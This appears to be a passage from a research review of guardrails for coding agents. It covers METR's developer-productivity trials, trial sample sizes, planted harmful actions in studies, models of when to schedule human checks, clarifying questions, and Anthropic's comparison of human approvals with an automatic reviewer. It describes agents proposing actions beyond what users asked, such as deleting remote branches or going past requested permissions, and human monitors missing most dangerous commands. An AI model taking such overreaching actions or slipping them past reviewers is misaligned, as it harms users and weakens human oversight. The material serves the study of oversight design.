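METR's 2025 trial illustrates most of these problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks in large software projects they already contributed to. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

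The developers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%.

Two features of the design matter for guardrail studies. The researchers fixed the list of tasks before assigning them, so AI could not change what counted as a task. They also used the forecasts to adjust for difficulty, with the regression

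log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the completion time, AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The change in time is e^β − 1. The adjustment made a considerable difference. Before it, tasks with AI took 34% longer, partly because chance had put slightly harder tasks in that group.

Compliance was good but not perfect. In labelled screen recordings, developers used no AI in 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it in 3 of the 54 where it was forbidden. Assignment therefore changed AI use in about 78% of tasks. If assignment had no other effect, the 19% delay from being allowed AI corresponds to a delay of roughly 25% from using it.

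Becker and colleagues also checked whether unfinished work biased the result. The developers failed to complete 13 assigned tasks and deliberately dropped 24 more, most often because a task proved too hard. Among developers who completed all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was 21%. The researchers could not rule out that task order affected the result, because developers chose which task to do next and may have saved one kind of task for when they were tired.

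METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The raw results pointed towards a speed-up. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But METR (2026) concluded in February that these figures were unreliable, mainly because of who and what was missing from the data:

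- More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI.
- Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.
- Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip forbade AI, and one finished none of them.
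- Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR believes that the missing developers and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger, but the remaining data can't show by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 6% speed-up over the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data. TFD chose those assumptions to favour a large effect, so the 20% figure shows how large an effect selection could hide and is not a corrected estimate.

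METR next surveyed 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, about how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast and, depending on the question's wording, 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects higher figures for speed than for value because AI lets people quickly finish tasks that would otherwise not have been worth doing. It also warns that the answers may not match reality. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

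The METR results do not measure safety friction, because METR varied access to AI and not the guardrails around it. A guardrail trial should lose fewer participants, since nobody has to give up their agent. But a developer used to an automatic reviewer may still refuse to go back to approval prompts, or may withhold the tasks with the most commands. If one setting has no checks, sensible developers will instead withhold work that touches a live database, which removes the tasks where guardrails matter most.

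METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or giving all participants a fixed set of tasks. A fixed set prevents developers from withholding tasks, but they no longer work on their own projects, so they may care less about what the agent deletes. METR also considered randomising by developer, which would reduce withholding but make refusals worse. Instead of timing each task, *Sidekick* scored everything a participant produced in an eight-minute session, including manual work done while the agent was busy. For developers who run several agents, a guardrail study could count all the accepted work from a two-hour session, so researchers would not have to divide an hour among three agents.

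### How many tasks a trial needs

Programming tasks vary so much in length that small delays are hard to detect. Researchers usually analyse the logarithm of completion time, because a few very long tasks would otherwise dominate the average. A standard deviation of 0.7 in log time means that a task one standard deviation above the middle takes about twice as long as the middle one. For a trial with two equal groups, or arms, the number of tasks needed in each is

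n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect in log time. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a 10% slowdown, δ is log 1.1, or 0.095, and n comes to about 850 tasks per arm.

| Effect to detect | Needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 20% slowdown | 230 tasks |
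| 10% slowdown | 850 tasks |
| 5% slowdown | 3,200 tasks |
| Harmful events falling from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 tasks |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks. Pay for the 1,700 tasks needed to detect a 10% slowdown would come to about $510,000, at METR's original average of two hours per task and rate of $150 an hour.

A standard deviation of 0.7 is realistic, since the interval METR published for its 2025 trial implies one of about 0.62 after the adjustment for forecasts. With 246 tasks, that trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown only if the true slowdown was about 25% or more. A trial of that size would probably miss a 10% slowdown from approval prompts.

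Forecasting how long each task will take is an easy way to reduce the number of tasks a trial needs. In METR's trial, forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. Adjusting for forecasts with that correlation in log time removes about a third of the variation, so a trial without them would need over 50% more tasks.

Randomising by developer raises the number of tasks needed, because tasks by the same person resemble each other. The sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per developer and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between developers. With ten tasks each and ρ at 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and 850 tasks per arm become about 1,600. In METR's data, the developer's identity added little to the regression once it included the forecast, so the true factor may be smaller.

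Very small studies can reveal how people use a guardrail but provide little evidence of how it affects time. *Vibe-GUIDE* had eight developers in each group. If times varied as much as in the calculation above, comparing groups of that size on a single task would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if one group took about 2.7 times as long as the other.

Harmful events are harder still to measure, because most tasks contain none. If a study finds no harmful events in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean tasks is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the data can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives an approximate upper limit on the rate. The same arithmetic applies to defects. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* found no bugs of the kinds its checkers looked for in any arm, so all 56 pairs of runs tied.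 The true rate could still be about 5%, and the result can't show whether the rules file prevents bugs.

A study needs about 47,000 tasks per arm to show that a guardrail halves the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 2,000. About 47 tasks would cause harm without the guardrail and 24 with it. At two hours per task, the two arms would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work. Companies with millions of sessions can collect that much data, but it is out of reach for a laboratory study.

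### Planting harmful actions

Because harmful events are rare, researchers create them. In the branch-cleanup task, for example, they could script the agent to propose deleting the remote branches when the developer had asked it to delete only the local ones, and record whether anyone stops it. If each planted action is clearly either caught or missed, researchers need only about 80 planted actions per arm to distinguish an 80% catch rate from a 60% one.

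The planted actions must be the same in each arm, because some are much easier to catch than others. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of silent defects that programmers fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A study that gave one arm harder defects could not separate the effect of the guardrail from the difference in defects. For the same reason, a catch rate from planted actions is a poor guide to catch rates outside the study unless the planted actions resemble what agents really do.

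A study can keep its conditions equal by replaying a recorded agent. *Task-State Governance* fixed the agent's steps and the timing and appearance of its errors, so both groups saw identical behaviour. When a participant intervened, the system matched the intervention to a branch of the script. A scripted agent can't look for a way around a block, which is a drawback for guardrail research because those retries are a large part of the friction from sandboxes and automatic reviewers.

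A study also needs harmless actions that resemble the planted dangerous ones, because otherwise a reviewer that blocks nearly everything will score well. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on dangerous tasks paired with harmless "twins". One reviewer, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks on one benchmark, but it blocked the command that caused the damage in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. Its false-block rate on the twins was also 8.8%, so on this test it could not tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

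Planting harmful actions distorts the results in several ways, most seriously by making such actions too frequent. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 actions exceeded what the user had asked for. A developer who meets a harmful action once in a thousand tasks has far less reason to read each prompt, so the catch rate measured in the study is probably too high for ordinary work. This error carries over into any estimate of harm. If agents attempt one harmful action per 1,000 tasks, an 80% catch rate implies that 0.2 per 1,000 get through, but the true figure is 0.6 if developers catch only 40% when harm is that rare.

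Participants who know that the database is fake have less at stake, so they may approve commands that they would refuse at work. They may also suspect a test and look for the trick. The first effect lowers the catch rate and the second raises it, and a single experiment can't show how far they cancel out.

Planted errors also distort completion time. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on careful checking and some on the repair. A study that plants an error in every task will record far more checking and repair than developers do on an ordinary day, so researchers should measure completion time on tasks without planted errors.

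### The missing trial

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned developers to guardrail settings and reported both time and errors. In October, Salerno and colleagues found no earlier research on how developers decide on individual permission requests as they arise. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in with the developer. It reports tests on synthetic interaction records but no formal user study, and it names a controlled laboratory study of task completion and the burden of interruptions as the most immediate next step.

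Yan's study comes closest to isolating the effect of a guardrail. It compared three permission designs among 113 people who supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands such as email and travel. One group wrote rules, another was asked about every action, and a third decided only on actions that a model escalated.

| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
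| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-writing group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (interval from 8.1 to 32.1). The rule-writing group was also 13 seconds faster, but the interval ran from 46 seconds faster to 21 seconds slower. The study therefore shows a difference in errors but does not establish whether the groups differed in time.

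Yan's experiment can't settle the question for programming, partly because it excluded people who worked in the software industry. The times cover only writing rules and answering prompts, since participants had no real work for the prompts to delay. The automatic reviewer had made its decisions before the study and escalated all seven unauthorised actions, so the experiment could not test what happens when a reviewer misses one. Yan also extended recruitment for the rule-writing group alone, so assignment was not fully random, although a separate analysis covers the participants from the original randomisation. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the results apply to each design as a whole and not to its individual features.

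*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* tested coding agents on programming tasks without developers and with permission prompts turned off. Its rules file advises the agent but doesn't enforce limits. Across the four agents, 98.2% of hidden tests passed without the file and 90.9% with it. Nearly all of that drop came from Codex CLI, which fell from 99.0% to 67.7% after it followed a rule that clashed with the task. Without Codex, the difference was 1.3 points. Experiments like this can repeat the same task many times under each setting because an agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last. They work well for measuring failed commands and retries, but they can't measure developers' attention.

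A decisive trial would combine these approaches. One version could compare three settings among 90 professional developers: no checks, approval prompts, and an automatic reviewer. Each developer would do a block of ten tasks, each about an hour long, under each setting. Fifteen developers would be randomly assigned to each of the six possible orders of the settings. The agent, its version and its sandbox would stay the same. Developers would work in disposable copies of real projects, with dummy passwords, so that the agent could do no lasting damage even without checks.

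Developers would submit and forecast all 30 tasks before learning which setting each task was assigned. The pay would be METR's original $150 an hour, or about $405,000 in total, because saving money on recruitment isn't worthwhile if it changes who takes part. The researchers would analyse every task under its assigned setting, record when developers changed it, and delete saved permission rules between blocks.

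Each block would contain one planted harmful action, at an unpredictable point in the later tasks, and one harmless twin. The time analysis would exclude the task with the planted action and the first task after each switch, leaving 720 tasks per setting. That is enough to detect a 10% slowdown from prompts, compared with no checks, if forecasts keep the standard deviation near METR's 0.62. The 90 planted actions per setting would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%. The 90 twins would be too few to estimate a false-block rate as low as 2% precisely, so the researchers would also have to label a sample of the ordinary actions that each guardrail stopped.

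Tool logs and screen recordings would separate the agent's idle time from the developer's attention time. Reviewers who did not know the guardrail setting would judge the finished code, and the researchers would record repairs to it for another four weeks. A longer version could randomise by developer and run for months, to test whether people who read every prompt in the first week still do so in the tenth.

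Even in this trial, one task in ten would include a planted harmful action. The trial could show which setting stops more of these actions and how much time that takes, but not how often agents attempt harmful actions when none are planted. That rate has to come from records of ordinary use.

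## When does a confirmation save more time than it costs?

Checking an agent's work always takes time, and saves time only if it catches a mistake early enough to prevent rework. No trial has measured both effects for coding agents, but a model can estimate them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed such model and examines after which steps of a long task an agent should stop and have a person confirm the work so far.

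In this model, a check comes after a series of steps and tests whether the result is right, whereas an approval prompt comes before an action. The model therefore accounts for time lost to mistakes, but not for damage an action does before the check.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks each, such as filling a shopping cart or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants compared the final result with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Participants reached the correction stage in 33 of the 40 trials.

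In programming, for example, an agent might rename a database column in eight files, one file per step, and make a mistake in the third. If the developer finds out at the end, the agent has to redo files three to eight. A check after the fourth file would have limited the rework to two files.

### The expected-time recursion

Suppose that a task has N steps and the developer has just confirmed that everything up to step i is right. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time still needed to finish the task correctly is

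T(i, j) = c + P(i, j)·V(j) + Σ F(i, m)·[(m − i)·d + x + (j − m + 1)·r + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | Time to confirm the result at a check |
| d | Time to inspect one step when looking for a mistake |
| x | Time to tell the agent how to correct the mistake |
| r | Time the agent takes to redo one step |
| p_m | Probability that the agent gets step m right if all earlier steps are right |
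| P(i, j) | Probability that steps i + 1 to j are all right: p_{i+1} × … × p_j |
| F(i, m) | Probability that step m is the first wrong one: p_{i+1} × … × p_{m−1} × (1 − p_m) |
| V(i) | Expected remaining time after step i with the best choice of next check, which is the smallest T(i, j); V(N) = 0 |

The developer always spends time c on the check. If all the steps are right, the task continues from step j. If step m is the first wrong one, the developer inspects m − i steps to find it and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the j − m + 1 steps from m to j. The process then resumes from step m − 1, because the redone steps can go wrong again. The formula omits the agent's first pass through the task because that pass takes the same time under any schedule. This version keeps the times constant across steps, whereas Zhou and colleagues let them vary.

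The remaining problem is choosing where to put the checks. A 16-step task has 32,768 possible schedules, because each of the first 15 steps may or may not have a check and the last step always has one. Dynamic programming avoids comparing them all by solving the end of the task first and reusing the answers. After a check at step 15, the next check can only come after step 16, which gives V(15). After a check at step 14, the next can come after step 15 or 16, and the algorithm keeps the shorter time as V(14). It works back to the start this way and evaluates only 136 intervals. The calculation leaves out the correction time x, because somebody has to correct each mistake no matter when it is found. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the algorithm can run again on the remaining steps.

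### A two-step task by hand

Suppose an agent does a two-step task and gets each step right 90% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time, and correction time is ignored.

Once the developer has confirmed the first step, checking the second takes 1 unit of time. There is a 10% chance that the second step is wrong, which adds 1 unit for diagnosing the error, 1 for redoing the step, and then another check. The expected time for the second step is therefore V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (2 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.33. If the developer checks after each step, the first step has the same expected time, so the total is about 2.7 units.

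If the developer checks only at the end, there are three possibilities after the first confirmation:

- Both steps are right (81%), and nothing more is needed.
- The first step is wrong (10%). Diagnosing costs 1, redoing both steps costs 2, and the developer is back at the start.
- Only the second step is wrong (9%). Diagnosing costs 2 because the developer reads both steps, redoing costs 1, and the second step still needs its check, at 1.33.

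The expected time E is 1 + 0.1 × (3 + E) + 0.09 × (3 + 1.33), which gives E = 1.69 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.9. The extra check makes the task slower.

At 50% accuracy the result reverses.

| Accuracy per step | Check after each step | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.5 |

These figures assume that the developer keeps the same schedule after an error. If the developer switches to the better schedule instead, the two longer times fall to about 2.6 and 8.25, but the same schedule is still faster in each case. The two schedules take equally long when the accuracy p satisfies p + p² = 1, which happens at about 62%.

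An unnecessary check adds more time than a useful one saves. At 90% accuracy, the extra check adds about 40% to the time taken, while at 50% it saves about 6%. Checks are more worthwhile in longer tasks, because an early mistake can spoil more later work. Under the same time assumptions and at 90% accuracy, a long task would go fastest with a check about every three steps.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. The participants supervised a simulated agent in three non-programming settings, where it added items to a shopping cart, edited an image, or played the cooking game Overcooked. In each setting, they did one task with the scheduled checks and a similar one with a single check at the end, in varying order. Both tasks contained a mistake at the same point.

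The average task time was 13.54% shorter with scheduled checks (228.86 seconds) than with one check at the end (264.70 seconds). The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for Overcooked. The Overcooked figure is less certain, because the published averages for the three settings match the overall average only if Overcooked contributed about 22 pairs of tasks instead of 48.

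The position of the mistake mattered more than the setting. Scheduled checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. The model predicts this pattern because an early mistake that nobody notices spoils nearly the whole task, while the final check catches one made near the end almost as soon as it happens.

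Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the extra checks to a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But the participants had no other work for the checks to interrupt.

### How far the result carries over

The 13.54% is an average over tasks that all contained a mistake. Participants also did one task without a mistake, so that they would not always expect one, but they did it under only one of the schedules. The accuracies that Zhou and colleagues assumed, from 87.5% to 93% per step over 8 to 16 steps, imply that about a third of runs would contain no mistake, and extra checks would only add time to those runs.

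Suppose that the extra checks save 36 seconds in a run with a mistake and take 30 seconds, an invented figure, in a run without one. If a third of runs have no mistake, the average saving is 14 seconds. The checks break even when about 45% of runs contain a mistake and lose 23 seconds per task when only 10% do, although a scheduler set up for such an accurate agent would place fewer checks. The study would understate the saving, however, if it spread mistakes evenly across steps, because nearly half of first mistakes in a 12-step task at 91% accuracy fall in the first four steps, where checks help most.

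The experiment is also weak evidence about developers who now approve every command, because it compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with more frequent checks only in a simulation. There, adding random checks saved time up to a point, after which they took more time than they saved, and the model's schedule did slightly better than the best random one. But the simulation used the same costs and the same routine as the model, so it could not reveal a wrong assumption in either.

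The assumption that people always notice a mistake when they check is doubtful. In 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents, participants failed to identify a mistake that was there, and a check that misses a mistake takes just as long without saving any time.

Most of the saving was in the agent's time. Averaged over both schedules, the agent's work accounted for 78% of completion time, confirming for 13% and diagnosing for 9%. Scheduled checks reduced redo time by 22% and diagnosis time by 17%. They also increased the total time spent confirming, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because it covered fewer steps. A developer who waits for the agent benefits directly from less redoing. One who works on something else benefits less and has to find their place again after each check.

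The model's most important omission for guardrails is irreversible harm, because it treats a wrong step as something the agent can redo. A check comes too late once an agent has deleted the only copy of a branch. Such a loss may add hardly any completion time, so a schedule that minimises time could leave the most dangerous command unchecked. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is, and including money and risk in the redo cost, but they tested neither idea.

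### What more accurate agents imply

Zhou and colleagues justified their accuracy figures partly with benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which newer ones have long since replaced. A short approximation shows what happens to the schedule as agents improve. Let q be the chance of a mistake at each step, and suppose that the developer checks every n steps. Confirming then costs c/n per step. A mistake falls on average in the middle of an interval, so the developer inspects about (n + 1)/2 steps and the agent redoes about as many. When q is small, the total cost per step is roughly

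c/n + q·(d + r)·(n + 1)/2,

which is lowest when n = √(2c / (q·(d + r))).

In one simulation of image editing, Zhou and colleagues set the time for confirming at 10 seconds, for diagnosing at 3 seconds per step and for redoing at 10 seconds per step. With those values, the formula gives these intervals.

| Mistakes by the agent | Best interval between checks |
|---|---|
| 9 in 100 steps | 4 steps |
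| 1 in 100 steps | 12 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 39 steps |

The number of checks needed grows with the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes needs about a third as many checks. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that only the final check remained in a 16-step task with 99% accuracy.

Better agents also take on longer tasks, so some intermediate checks remain. An agent that completes 90% of its 100-step tasks without a mistake makes about one mistake per 1,000 steps. For this agent, the formula gives two or three checks per task, including the final one. But three evenly spaced checks are expected to save only about 24 seconds compared with a single check, on a task that takes the agent nearly 17 minutes. At that level of accuracy, saving time is a weak reason to interrupt a developer.

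The best interval between checks also depends on how long it takes to redo a step and to resume work after a check. If the agent redid a step in 2 seconds instead of 10, the best interval would be about 60% longer. If the developer also needed a minute to resume work after each check, it would be more than two and a half times as long.

For coding agents, the formula may also overestimate the time needed to redo lost work. *RippleCP* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) measured how long agents took to recover from a failure with and without a saved snapshot of their work, on 12 tasks from a benchmark of real software bugs. The first snapshot protected 156.5 seconds of work and shortened recovery by 100 seconds. A second snapshot, one step later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but made recovery 1.1 seconds slower. The agent worked out the solution again instead of replaying its lost steps, so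 the time it had spent was a poor guide to the time it would need. This was a small pilot with automatic snapshots and no human checks. If the pattern holds, closely spaced checks save less time than the formula predicts.

Checks should sometimes be unevenly spaced. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a task with a cluster of unreliable steps in the middle, the algorithm concentrated its checks there. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) models a different case, in which each review covers everything produced so far and takes longer as the work grows. In the version where the agent's work drifts randomly, the formula implies that each gap between reviews should be longer than the last by a fixed amount. A developer would then check a new feature often at first and less often as it nears completion.

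### Asking early instead of checking later

Many early mistakes are misunderstandings, which a question could prevent. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, 51% because it has changed more than they requested, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. In the branch-cleanup example, the agent could ask "local or remote?" at the start, and a short answer would resolve the ambiguity.

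Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly such an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
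|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, general tool-use tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% |
| Goal, coding tasks | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| Input, coding tasks | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% |

In the tool-use tasks, telling the agent what it should deliver lost nearly all its value by the halfway point. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any information that arrives after the middle does more harm than good, but their coding results contradict this, since late answers still beat no answer. The number of wasted actions in the coding tasks did rise, from 0.7 when the answer came at the 10% point to 10.4 when it came at the 90% point. The coding results come from only 18 task variants.

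Agents that decided for themselves when to ask questions asked late or not at all. In tests on simulated office work, with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

*SWE-Clar* (2026) compared two ways of building software from incomplete client requirements. The agent either had to ask all its questions before coding or could alternate between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 49.0 for its finished software when it asked first and 26.0 when it could alternate. This may be because new answers repeatedly disrupted decisions the agent had already made.

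### Which questions are worth the developer's time

Early questions also take up the user's attention, so an agent has to choose them well. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to question the user before a coding agent starts work. They removed information from 250 bug reports and tested CLARITI on them.

| Source of questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
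|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full bug report, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

If each answer takes 30 seconds, CLARITI's questions take 90 seconds to answer and raise the chance of success by 14.4 percentage points. They save time overall if a failed task wastes more than about 10 minutes of the developer's time. For GPT-5's questions, the threshold is about 19 minutes. The 30 seconds is an assumption, because a model answered the questions in place of a developer. Even CLARITI asked many unhelpful questions, since only about 37% were about missing information that the full bug report contained.

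A separate component can also help an agent recognise when it needs to ask. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), a coding agent with a separate detector for missing information solved 69.4% of incomplete tasks, while a single agent that did both the detecting and the coding solved 61.2%. *CONTRA* (2026) tested a method that generates many possible questions and then discards the irrelevant ones. In tests on four coding agents with a limit of five questions, this method identified the necessary questions better than the other methods did. Neither result measures developers' time.

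In theory, an agent should ask whenever the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a procedure that matched or beat hand-tuned thresholds in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. A simple limit on the number of questions may save more attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. It scored each question's demand on the user's attention from 1 to 3, with higher scores for questions that were hard to read or unnecessary. Limiting agents to between one and three questions cut the total demand by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. An adapted version of Dong and colleagues' rule demanded slightly more attention than letting the agents ask freely.

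A three-question limit suits clarifying questions better than safety prompts. If safety prompts counted toward the limit, an agent that had used up its questions would have to either abandon a dangerous command or run it without asking. Zhang and colleagues were therefore right to exempt mandatory confirmations in their main analysis.

### Learning from a developer's past decisions

Developers differ in how often they want an agent to check in. *Hedwig* surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. The paper's coding agent adjusts to such preferences by learning from the developer's approvals, denials and corrections.

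Hedwig scores each proposed action using 13 features, such as the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the developer has denied similar actions. In a demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead but appeared in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 required the developer's approval. The developer can also set fixed rules, which the software enforces regardless of the model's output.

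The researchers compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They trained Hedwig on invented decisions by a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. A separate model judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review.

| Developer | Reviews wanted | Hedwig | Claude Code |
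|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | Asked 6 times, covering all 4 | Asked twice, covering 2 |
| Permissive | 0 | Asked 4 times | Never asked |

Claude Code missed two changes that its instructions told it to raise, so written instructions do not reliably produce check-ins. The test cannot rank the two systems, because the researchers ran each condition only once, left out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts and measured no times. Their figure of two seconds for a needless check-in also leaves out any time the developer may need to return to other work.

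Outside programming, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 400 browsing sessions by 20 people to predict when a user would step in (*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*). The trained models' prediction accuracy was 61% to 63% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained models'. In a further study, users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful, though this measures opinion rather than time saved.

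A system can also predict a person's decision correctly when that decision is unsafe. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a system that predicted users' permission choices with 94.4% accuracy when it was confident, and 66.9% when it knew nothing about the user's past choices. The same research found that people tend to grant agents more access than they should, and a system that learns from such decisions will repeat them. The risk is greatest with approval fatigue, when a run of careless approvals looks like growing trust and leads the agent to ask less often. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews each change, which might help it distinguish trust from fatigue.

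## How often do people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them?

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts, and about one in seven stopped it. Anthropic used the result to justify making its automatic reviewer the default in Claude Code.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the verdicts of auto mode, its automatic reviewer, on the same commands.

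The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automatic reviewer stopped 937 (89%). The reviewer stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped 6 that the reviewer allowed. Both stopped 137 commands and allowed 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
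| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the reviewer blocked (15%). Having a tester double-check everything the reviewer let through would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). People might do better if they saw only a few doubtful commands a day, but the experiment did not test this.

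With this many testers, the human catch rate could range from about 12% to 16% by chance alone. The reviewer's 89% is less certain than it looks because Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it showed ten commands to about 105 testers each, the 89% could reflect little more than the reviewer blocking nine of the ten.

The published account gives no times, so the experiment can't show how much the prompts slowed the testers. It also omits how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in these sessions. This is a serious gap, because a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers' 13.6% is also hard to interpret, because if they refused harmless commands at the same rate, they could not tell harmful commands from harmless ones. In March, Anthropic reported that the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in its own staff's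 sessions, but that was an earlier version doing different work.

### Did the testers stop paying attention?

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%. The reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic takes the decline as a sign that people do worse as sessions get longer, as expected from approval fatigue.

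But Anthropic does not say how it chose when the dangerous command appeared. Even if it chose at random, only testers who got through 50 prompts could see the command that late, and people who click without reading get through more prompts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of testers are careful and catch 25% of dangerous commands throughout the session, while the other 40% are hasty and catch 5% throughout. Early in the session, the average catch rate is 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%. If only the hasty testers reach 50 prompts, the average falls to 5% by then. This is exactly the fall seen in the experiment, although nobody's attention has changed. A study could rule this out by giving every tester the same number of prompts and randomly choosing the position of the dangerous one before the session starts.

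Tiredness during the session can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because they missed about 83% of those they saw early on. If their catch rate had stayed at that early level, they would have stopped 17% overall instead of 13.6%. Some may have already had the habit of clicking through prompts after months of doing it at work, but Anthropic has not published how much they had used coding agents.

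Research on security warnings offers firmer evidence that repetition itself reduces attention, an effect called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 102 students for three weeks as they installed apps on their own phones. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and used a quiz to check that they knew which four. The refusal rate for risky apps still fell from 87% to 64%. The students saw fewer than five permission warnings per weekday, whereas developers may answer that many prompts in a few minutes.

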